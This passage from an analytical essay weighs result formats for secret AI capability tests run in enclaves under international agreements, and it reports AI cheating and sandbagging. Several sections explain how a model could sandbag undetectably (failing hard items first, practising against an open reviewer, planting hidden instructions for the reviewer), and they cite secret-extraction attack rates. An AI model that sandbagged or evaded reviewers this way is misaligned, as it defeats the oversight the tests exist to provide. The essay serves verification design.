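The prototype also shows that an honest set-up can weaken a model. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit the enclave's memory by storing its weights less precisely. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the graphics chip, where it also had more room for text. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. A drop of 7.5 points would put many dangerous models under the red line.

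The check adds little to the information the result can disclose. If a fingerprint were wrong, the enclave would refuse to run, which counts as a failed test. This is a third possible outcome, so the capacity is 1.58 bits. The fingerprint of the test items should include a long random number, or the tested state could use it to confirm guesses about the items' contents.

A correct fingerprint shows that the agreed file ran, but not that the file is the state's best model or that nobody trained it to sandbag. Both states also have to trust the maker of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a single broken enclave could then expose the secrets.

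### Reference models

Besides comparing old and new items, reference models can show whether the test itself works, provided both sides already know the models' abilities. If a harmless model gets "over the line", the items may be too easy or the scoring may accept wrong answers. If a capable model gets "under the line", the scoring may reject correct answers or the instructions may be poor.

The enclave only has to report whether the reference models scored as expected, which adds at most 1 bit to the disclosure. Releasing their scores would disclose much more, and the tested state could then study the same models itself to work out what the test covers.

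A capable reference model may be hard to find, because an agreement that restricts models over the red line can hardly require both states to own one. The testing state could submit its own secret model, but its rival would have to trust its claims about that model's ability. A shared model somewhat below the line would be safer. The testing state would first run the shared model at home and commit to a range, such as 20 to 35 passes, and the enclave would check that the score fell within that range.

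The states can also reverse the check by running the tested model on a public test. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, reproducing the score that DeepSeek had reported on a public science test to rule out errors in its own set-up. If a model scored far lower inside the enclave than in its published results, the testing state would suspect that something was lowering its performance. CAISI also used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, but a state that hopes for an "under the line" result has less reason to recommend good settings than a developer who wants a high score.

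Neither check reveals a model that fails only on questions about cyberattacks. Suppose sandbagging accounts for half of the 20% doubt and other faults for the rest. If the identity check and the reference models ruled out all the other faults, an "under the line" verdict would still leave an 8.6% probability that the model was over the line, compared with 11.5% without the checks and 4.5% for a sound test.

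### A reviewer inside the enclave

Someone has to read the transcripts to look for sandbagging or cheating. In the double-blind pilot with Google's model, the evaluator's staff read them outside the enclave. Rival states could instead agree on an AI model to read all the transcripts inside the enclave and report only a short finding.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions and the outputs it may give. For the millionaires' problem, the only permitted outputs could be "first" and "second". The model must also retain nothing between uses.

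A fixed list of outputs limits the leakage even if the reviewer misbehaves. If the reviewer can report only "no sign of cheating or deliberate failure", "signs found" or "unable to tell", its report adds at most 1.58 bits to the leakage, although it has read 6.8 million bits of responses.

It could also have handled the disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer would have marked each attempt that involved cheating, and the enclave would have released two verdicts, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. Counting it as success can only raise the score, so there are three possible results: below the threshold under both rules, above it under both, or above it only when cheating counts as success. These carry at most 1.58 bits, and a government that received the third would have known that the verdict depended on the scoring rule.

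Letting the reviewer write freely is much riskier. Duddu and He tested this with what they call a trusted model environment, an enclave where a model answers questions about secret data while other software controls what gets out. They tried three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model held a document with confidential names and other parties asked questions about it. In the others, it compared several parties' private sets or searched a private database.

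Without extra protection, queries designed to extract secrets succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such queries, then added a monitor that read every answer and a rewriter that removed any secrets the monitor found. The success rate fell to between 0% and 4%, or up to 5% for queries that asked the model to describe or spell out a secret instead of stating it.

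In the document experiment, protecting an answer took longer than producing it. A model answered in 2 to 3 seconds, the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. The models' accuracy on unrelated questions fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. The signed proofs of what had run added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute to fingerprint the model at the start.

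A company may accept a leak rate of 4%, but at that rate 200 hostile queries would produce about eight leaks. The true rate may be higher. Duddu and He checked for paraphrased secrets with a judge based on Qwen3-8B, the same model as the monitor, so the judge may have missed the same leaks the monitor did. They also told the monitor beforehand which parts of each document were secret, and they did not consider attacks on the enclave hardware.

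In their design, the model always generates the same number of tokens, so an observer cannot infer the length of its answer from the time it takes. A reviewer with a fixed list would need the same feature.

A reviewer model's finding is still an opinion. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on assumptions about how a model behaves, rather than on mathematical assumptions as cryptography does. In practice, full attestation also requires the reviewer to be an open model, so that both sides can inspect it. But the tested state could then practise against the reviewer until it found a way to sandbag undetected. The tested model's responses might also contain hidden instructions to the reviewer.

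METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. A finding of "no sign" would therefore be weak evidence that a model behaves well.

### Opening a sample of items

The reviewer mainly helps the testing state. To contest an "over the line" verdict, the tested state would want to see some of the items its model passed, and the enclave could open a few at random.

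Suppose the model passed 57 items. The verdict is wrong if at least 18 of those passes were undeserved, because that leaves 39. If exactly 18 were undeserved, the chance that a random sample of ten contains at least one of them is

1 − C(39, 10)/C(57, 10) ≈ 98.5%.

Even a sample of five items would include an unsound one 86% of the time. The enclave should draw the sample only after the challenge, by a method that neither state can predict. Otherwise, the testing state could ensure the sample contained only sound items.

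A small sample usually reveals widespread faults but gives only a rough estimate of their number. If three of the ten sampled passes were undeserved, the 95% interval for the whole group would run from about 6 to 34 of the 57. The tested state would have shown that the test had faults, but not that the verdict was wrong. The agreement would need a rule for this case, such as requiring a new test with new items whenever the sample contains two or more undeserved passes.

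Opening items discloses far more bits than the other checks. If each item and its scoring rule took 500 tokens, opening ten items could give the tested state up to 85,000 bits. The testing state would also have to retire those items. A tested state that challenged every verdict could collect 120 items a year, so the agreement would have to ration challenges.

If items are too dangerous to share, the two states could use a version that discloses less. The agreed reviewer would examine the ten passes and report only how many were undeserved. That report has 11 possible answers, so its capacity is about 3.5 bits. But the tested state would again be relying on a judgement about items it can't see.

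The testing state could use the same procedure to contest an "under the line" verdict. It would ask to read ten failed responses and look for refusals or suspiciously simple mistakes. Those responses could carry up to 340,000 bits about the model. A well-trained sandbagging model would make believable mistakes, so the sample might show nothing wrong.

### Publishing the items later

The testing state can instead disclose its items later. It commits to them before the test by giving the tested state their fingerprint, and publishes them after it retires the set. The tested state recalculates the fingerprint to confirm these are the items from the test. It can then check the items for errors and rerun its archived model on them.

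The testing state can also reveal a few items while keeping the rest secret, if the fingerprint is built as a Merkle tree. Each item gets its own fingerprint, and the enclave combines these in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. Duddu and He use this structure to let each party verify its own result without seeing anyone else's. To prove that an item belonged to a set of 200, the testing state shows the item and up to eight other fingerprints. As before, every item needs its own random number so that nobody can test guesses about the items that stay secret.

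The commitment discloses nothing useful about the items while the set is in use. Once the set is published, the tested state can see whether the testing state abused its choice of questions. It would be obvious if all the items in a set of 200 depended on one classified fact, and the risk of discovery might deter a government from writing such a set.

The correction may come too late to matter. A state that had to withdraw a model in January because of faulty items might not be able to prove the items were faulty until December. If the testing state withheld weapons questions as too dangerous to publish, the tested state could never check the items that matter most.

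### What the checks cost together

The checks reduce the secrecy that a coarse format provides. Suppose the enclave reports the verdict, whether the reference models scored as expected, and which of three possible findings the reviewer made. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and a wrong fingerprint is a 13th possible result. The table compares this report with simpler ones, using the feedback formula for 200 items after twelve evaluations.

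| Report from the enclave | Possible results | Bits per evaluation | Bits after twelve | Worst-case error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| Verdict or "no valid result" | 3 | 1.58 | 19 | 21 |
| Verdict with each check listed | 13 | 3.7 | 44 | 29 |
| Aggregate score, no checks | 201 | 7.65 | 92 | 41 |

The 13-result report discloses less than half as much as an aggregate score and gives the testing state more evidence about whether to believe an "under the line" verdict. The three-result version discloses even less, but neither state would know what had gone wrong or how to fix it.

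An invalid result also needs a consequence. If it counted as neither verdict, a state with a dangerous model could deliberately trigger the reviewer's warning in every evaluation and never receive an "over the line" verdict. If it counted as "over the line", the testing state could get a harmless model restricted by submitting a broken reference range. A retest on new items, with a limit on how many retests each side may cause, would reduce both risks but would require more items and disclose more bits.

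## The arguments for each format

Rivals would have to choose a result format before the first test, and each would weigh what it could learn against what it could lose. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. For some agreements, no level of monitoring would catch cheating without exposing too much.

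### When no level of monitoring works

Coe and Vaynman model a state that may arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability *τ*. Arming costs *k* and brings a gain of *G* if it succeeds. The agreement offers the state a reward of up to *S*, which it loses if it succeeds or gets caught. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, the state will comply if

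(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *λ* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. Monitoring then has to detect at least 39% of unfinished efforts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If that maximum were 30%, no agreement would be possible.

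A coarser result made one agreement possible during the Cold War. In early 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. American officials later decided they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites. In the next round, they proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from this system, but the risk to secrets fell by much more than the ability to detect violations, and the two sides signed a treaty.

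How a coarser format affects AI evaluations depends on which details it removes. Replacing an aggregate score with a verdict doesn't weaken detection, because the same score is compared with the threshold of 40 either way. Detection may weaken if a score replaces the transcripts, because nobody can read the responses for signs of sandbagging. A test that normally catches 96% of dangerous models would catch 48% if half of them sandbagged successfully, above the 39% minimum in the example. If 80% did, it would catch only 19%, and the agreement would fail no matter how well it protected secrets.

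When AI tests are repeated, detailed results can make cheating harder to detect, because the tested state can use them to learn to fail the items. Giving that state coarser results can therefore improve later detection as well as protect the testing state's questions. This differs from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which more openness always makes cheating easier to detect.

The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state might face punishment even if it complied. In the running example, false alarms would be common for AI models just under the red line.

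### Verdict only

The case for releasing only a verdict has three premises:

1. The agreement restricts a model only if it reaches the red line.
2. A verdict is enough to decide whether the restrictions apply.
3. Any further detail costs one of the states a secret without helping to enforce the agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives another reason for the tested state to prefer this format. The state can't inspect the secret questions for attempts to extract information, but the questions can't extract much if the only output is "pass" or "fail".

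The third premise is the weakest, because a state that doesn't believe a verdict is unlikely to act on it. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. Supporters of a verdict can reply that the enclave could check for cheating and add a short finding. But the two states would have to agree on those checks beforehand, and the checks might miss a new kind of sandbagging.

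Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a method in which the monitored state keeps records of what its computers did, and its rival holds only the records' digital fingerprints. The rival can later ask for newer software to examine the old records in a sealed environment. In an AI evaluation, the tested state could keep the encrypted transcripts in the same way. If researchers discovered a new form of sandbagging in June, software in the sealed environment could search responses from January for it and release only a short finding.

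### A verdict as intelligence

Even a one-bit result can be valuable to a rival. A government that sees an "over the line" verdict learns that the other state has achieved the capability. It might then speed up its own programme, strengthen its defences or direct its spies towards the company responsible.

An "under the line" verdict can also harm the state being tested. Coe and Vaynman describe British objections to arms inspections in the early 1930s. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on the promise if inspectors saw the stocks. A state that benefits from a reputation for advanced AI would have a similar reason to hide a poor result.

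This objection applies more to testing itself than to the verdict format, since every finer format also reveals the verdict. But it shows that limiting a result to a few bits doesn't guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitored state check both the content and the quantity of what leaves a secure computer. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter when the computer handles model weights and customer data.

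The states could hide some of this information by testing several companies' models together and releasing only "all under" or "at least one over". If any were over, the rival would learn that at least one company had reached the line, but not which. The agreement would then have to restrict every model in the group until a further test identified which models were over.

Refusing to release a result is also a signal, though not always a reliable one. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspections could have revealed how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement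 could include a presumption that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, or could define the refusal itself as a violation.

Suppose a testing state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's model is dangerous. It expects a state with a dangerous model to refuse 60% of the time and a state with a harmless one to refuse 10% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of danger to 72%. If states with harmless models refused 40% of the time because they feared espionage, the probability would rise only to 39%.

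A tested state shouldn't be able to see its score before deciding whether to release it. A state whose model passed 12 items would probably publish the score to reassure its rival, so if a state withheld its score after an "under the line" verdict, its rival would suspect a score closer to 39. Automatic release under rules fixed in advance would prevent that inference.

### Aggregate score

An aggregate score can give early warning. If three successive models pass 12, 25 and 38 items, the scores show that the models are approaching the red line quickly, whereas the verdict is "under the line" each time. If a government needs six months to prepare its defences, the first "over the line" verdict may come too late. Scores also let states respond differently to different results. A score of 41 might lead to a second test, and a score of 120 to an immediate halt to the model's release.

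But a military planner would value the same information for other reasons. The leading state could see how quickly its rival was catching up, and the rival could see how far it had to go. A tested state that wanted to cheat could also learn from the score how many more items its model had to fail.

The warning is also least reliable about dishonest states, where a government needs it most. A model that sandbags could score 12 in every test while its real ability improved. The agreement could provide the same warning without full scores by adding a second line at 30 passes. The enclave would report "under both lines", "between the lines" or "over both lines", which reveals far less than one of 201 possible scores.

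### Per-item scores for the testing state

The argument for per-item scores depends on giving them only to the testing state. That state knows the items, so it can use the scores to find faulty questions and compare successive models. The tested state would receive only a verdict, so it would learn no more about the items than under a verdict-only format.

Per-item scores may also expose careless sandbagging. Suppose the testing state's own models pass most of 100 easy items and few of 100 hard ones. If its rival's model passes 10 of the easy items and 25 of the hard ones, the total of 35 looks unremarkable, but the pattern suggests the model failed easy items on purpose. A more careful model would fail the hard items first and leave no such pattern.

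The main danger of per-item scores is that the testing state chooses the items. It could use a verdict to probe for one unrelated secret, but per-item scores would let it probe for up to 200 at once.

Reciprocal testing wouldn't necessarily make the exchange fair, because the state with the more capable model would reveal more. Coe and Vaynman report that between the world wars, the United States similarly expected to lose more from what inspections revealed about it than it would gain. The enclave could instead compare the easy and hard items itself and report only whether the pattern was suspicious.

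### Transcripts for a small panel

An expert who reads the responses might recognise cheating that no agreed program would catch. The states could let a few experts cleared by both sides read the responses in a guarded room and report only whether they trusted the verdict. One evaluation produces about 300,000 words, which one person could read in about 20 hours. Coe and Vaynman write that a third party that revealed only whether a state was complying would, in principle, avoid the conflict between transparency and security altogether.

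However, both states would need to trust the panel. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A state might also fear that the panel would ignore evidence against its rival.

The risk of a leak grows with the size of the panel. If each member independently had a 5% chance of leaking, a panel of six would have a 26% chance of at least one leak. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect a program to confirm that it neither stores nor transmits anything it shouldn't, but can't get the same guarantee about a person. An expert could leak a new method of attack without remembering the whole transcript, because the method might fit into a few sentences.

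Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. This could stop a member from removing notes, but not from remembering what they had read. A panel therefore suits rare disputes better than routine evaluations.

### What verification proposals say about results

Proposals for verifying AI agreements explain how to protect the computation in much more detail than what should come out of it.

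*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets three conditions for model evaluations: evaluators must have the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. Its section on evaluations doesn't specify a result format. The closest it comes is a warning that deciding what information evaluators could access would be complicated in tests where they retrain a model or examine its internal workings. One purpose it gives for testing is to check that AI capabilities are advancing slowly. A single verdict couldn't show this, so the states would need scores or several red lines.

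Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. In their framework, a secure computer may take in much information but release only a little, such as a finding that a state has complied. One possible rule would require a model to score below a set value on a risk test, and a pass-or-fail verdict would be enough to enforce it. But they mention a "pass" or "fail" output only as an example, not as a requirement.

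They also suggest how to respond to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area. If these failed, it could demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties.

In Cankaya's proposal, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both states would agree on the output format in advance, and the output would be minimal by default. After a clean check, it might contain only the fingerprints of the records examined. If the check found a problem, the output could identify the suspicious records.

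Three separate computers would perform each check, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, and nothing would come out unless their results matched. A state could leak one bit by deliberately making its computer disagree, so the parties would need a limit on such faults. Cankaya's draft leaves open the size of that limit, the software and the criteria for judging a model, but it cites an existing design for an AI auditor that can answer only true, false, unsure or error.

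Harack writes that one state can check another's private data because it "sees only the results of the computation". He recognises that both sides have secrets to protect, but doesn't specify whether the results are a verdict, a score or a transcript. He also doubts that current enclaves could withstand a determined attack by a great power, and proposes a neutral data centre under joint supervision.

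### The formats compared

| Format | Recipient | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict | Both states | Deciding whether restrictions apply | Gives no evidence that the test was sound |
| Aggregate score | Both states | Early warning and graded responses | Reveals a rival's progress but not sandbagging |
| Per-item scores | Testing state only | Finding faulty items and suspicious patterns | The items may probe for unrelated secrets |
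| Transcript | Small cleared panel | Finding unexpected kinds of cheating | Panel members may leak or take sides |

### A stepwise design

The states don't have to use the same format for every result. In the running example, they could agree on these steps:

1. The enclave grades the 200 items and keeps the score secret.
2. If the score is 0–30 or 50–200, the enclave releases only the verdict.
3. If the score is 31–49, the enclave releases the exact score to both states.
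4. Either state may challenge a result a limited number of times a year. The agreed AI reviewer then examines a random sample of responses and reports a short finding.
5. If the reviewer can't settle the dispute, the cleared panel reads the transcripts.

A model with 57 passes would get "over the line", and one with 12 would get "under the line". A model with 38 passes would be reported as 38, and the states might agree to test it again before its release.

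Moving to step 3 reveals that the score was close, even before anyone sees the number. A recipient who thought every score from 0 to 200 was equally likely would now have only 19 possibilities left, a gain of

log<sub>2</sub>(201/19) ≈ 3.4 bits.

The exact score then adds about 4.2 bits. Stopping at step 2 also reveals more than an ordinary verdict would, because any score from 31 to 39 would have led to step 3. "Under the line" therefore means a score of 0–30 here, rather than the usual 0–39.

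Steps 1 to 3 have 21 possible results, so they can reveal at most 4.4 bits, compared with 7.65 for an aggregate score. The average amount revealed depends on how often scores are close to the red line. If every score is equally likely, the design reveals about 1.4 bits on average. If the recipient knows that the model's true pass rate is exactly 20%, the average is about 4.3 bits, nearly as much as an aggregate score would reveal. States that train their models to stay just under the red line would therefore lose most of the protection. They would also receive exact scores in the range where those scores are most useful for keeping a model under the line.

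If the score was close, the enclave could test more instead of disclosing more. It would run 600 reserve items and release a verdict on all 800 items, with the red line at 160 passes. For a model with a true pass rate of 22%, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall from 22% to about 8%. But the extra test would take more time and electricity, so whoever ran the building could tell that the first score had been close.

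Random extra tests would make that clue less reliable. Suppose 10% of scores are close, and the enclave also runs the reserve items for a random 10% of the other models. An observer who notices an extra test would put the chance of a close score at 53% instead of 100%. The enclave could remove the clue entirely by running all 800 items every time, but then the states would have no reason to base any verdict on only 200.

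Whether a state challenges a verdict can also reveal information. If the testing state challenges an "under the line" verdict, the tested state may suspect that its rival has a spy or some other source. If the tested state accepts an "over the line" verdict without a challenge, the testing state may conclude that its rival's own tests gave the same answer. If the states submitted challenges secretly, the enclave could help hide them by also sending the reviewer some undisputed results at random. Both states would still notice if a dispute reached the panel.
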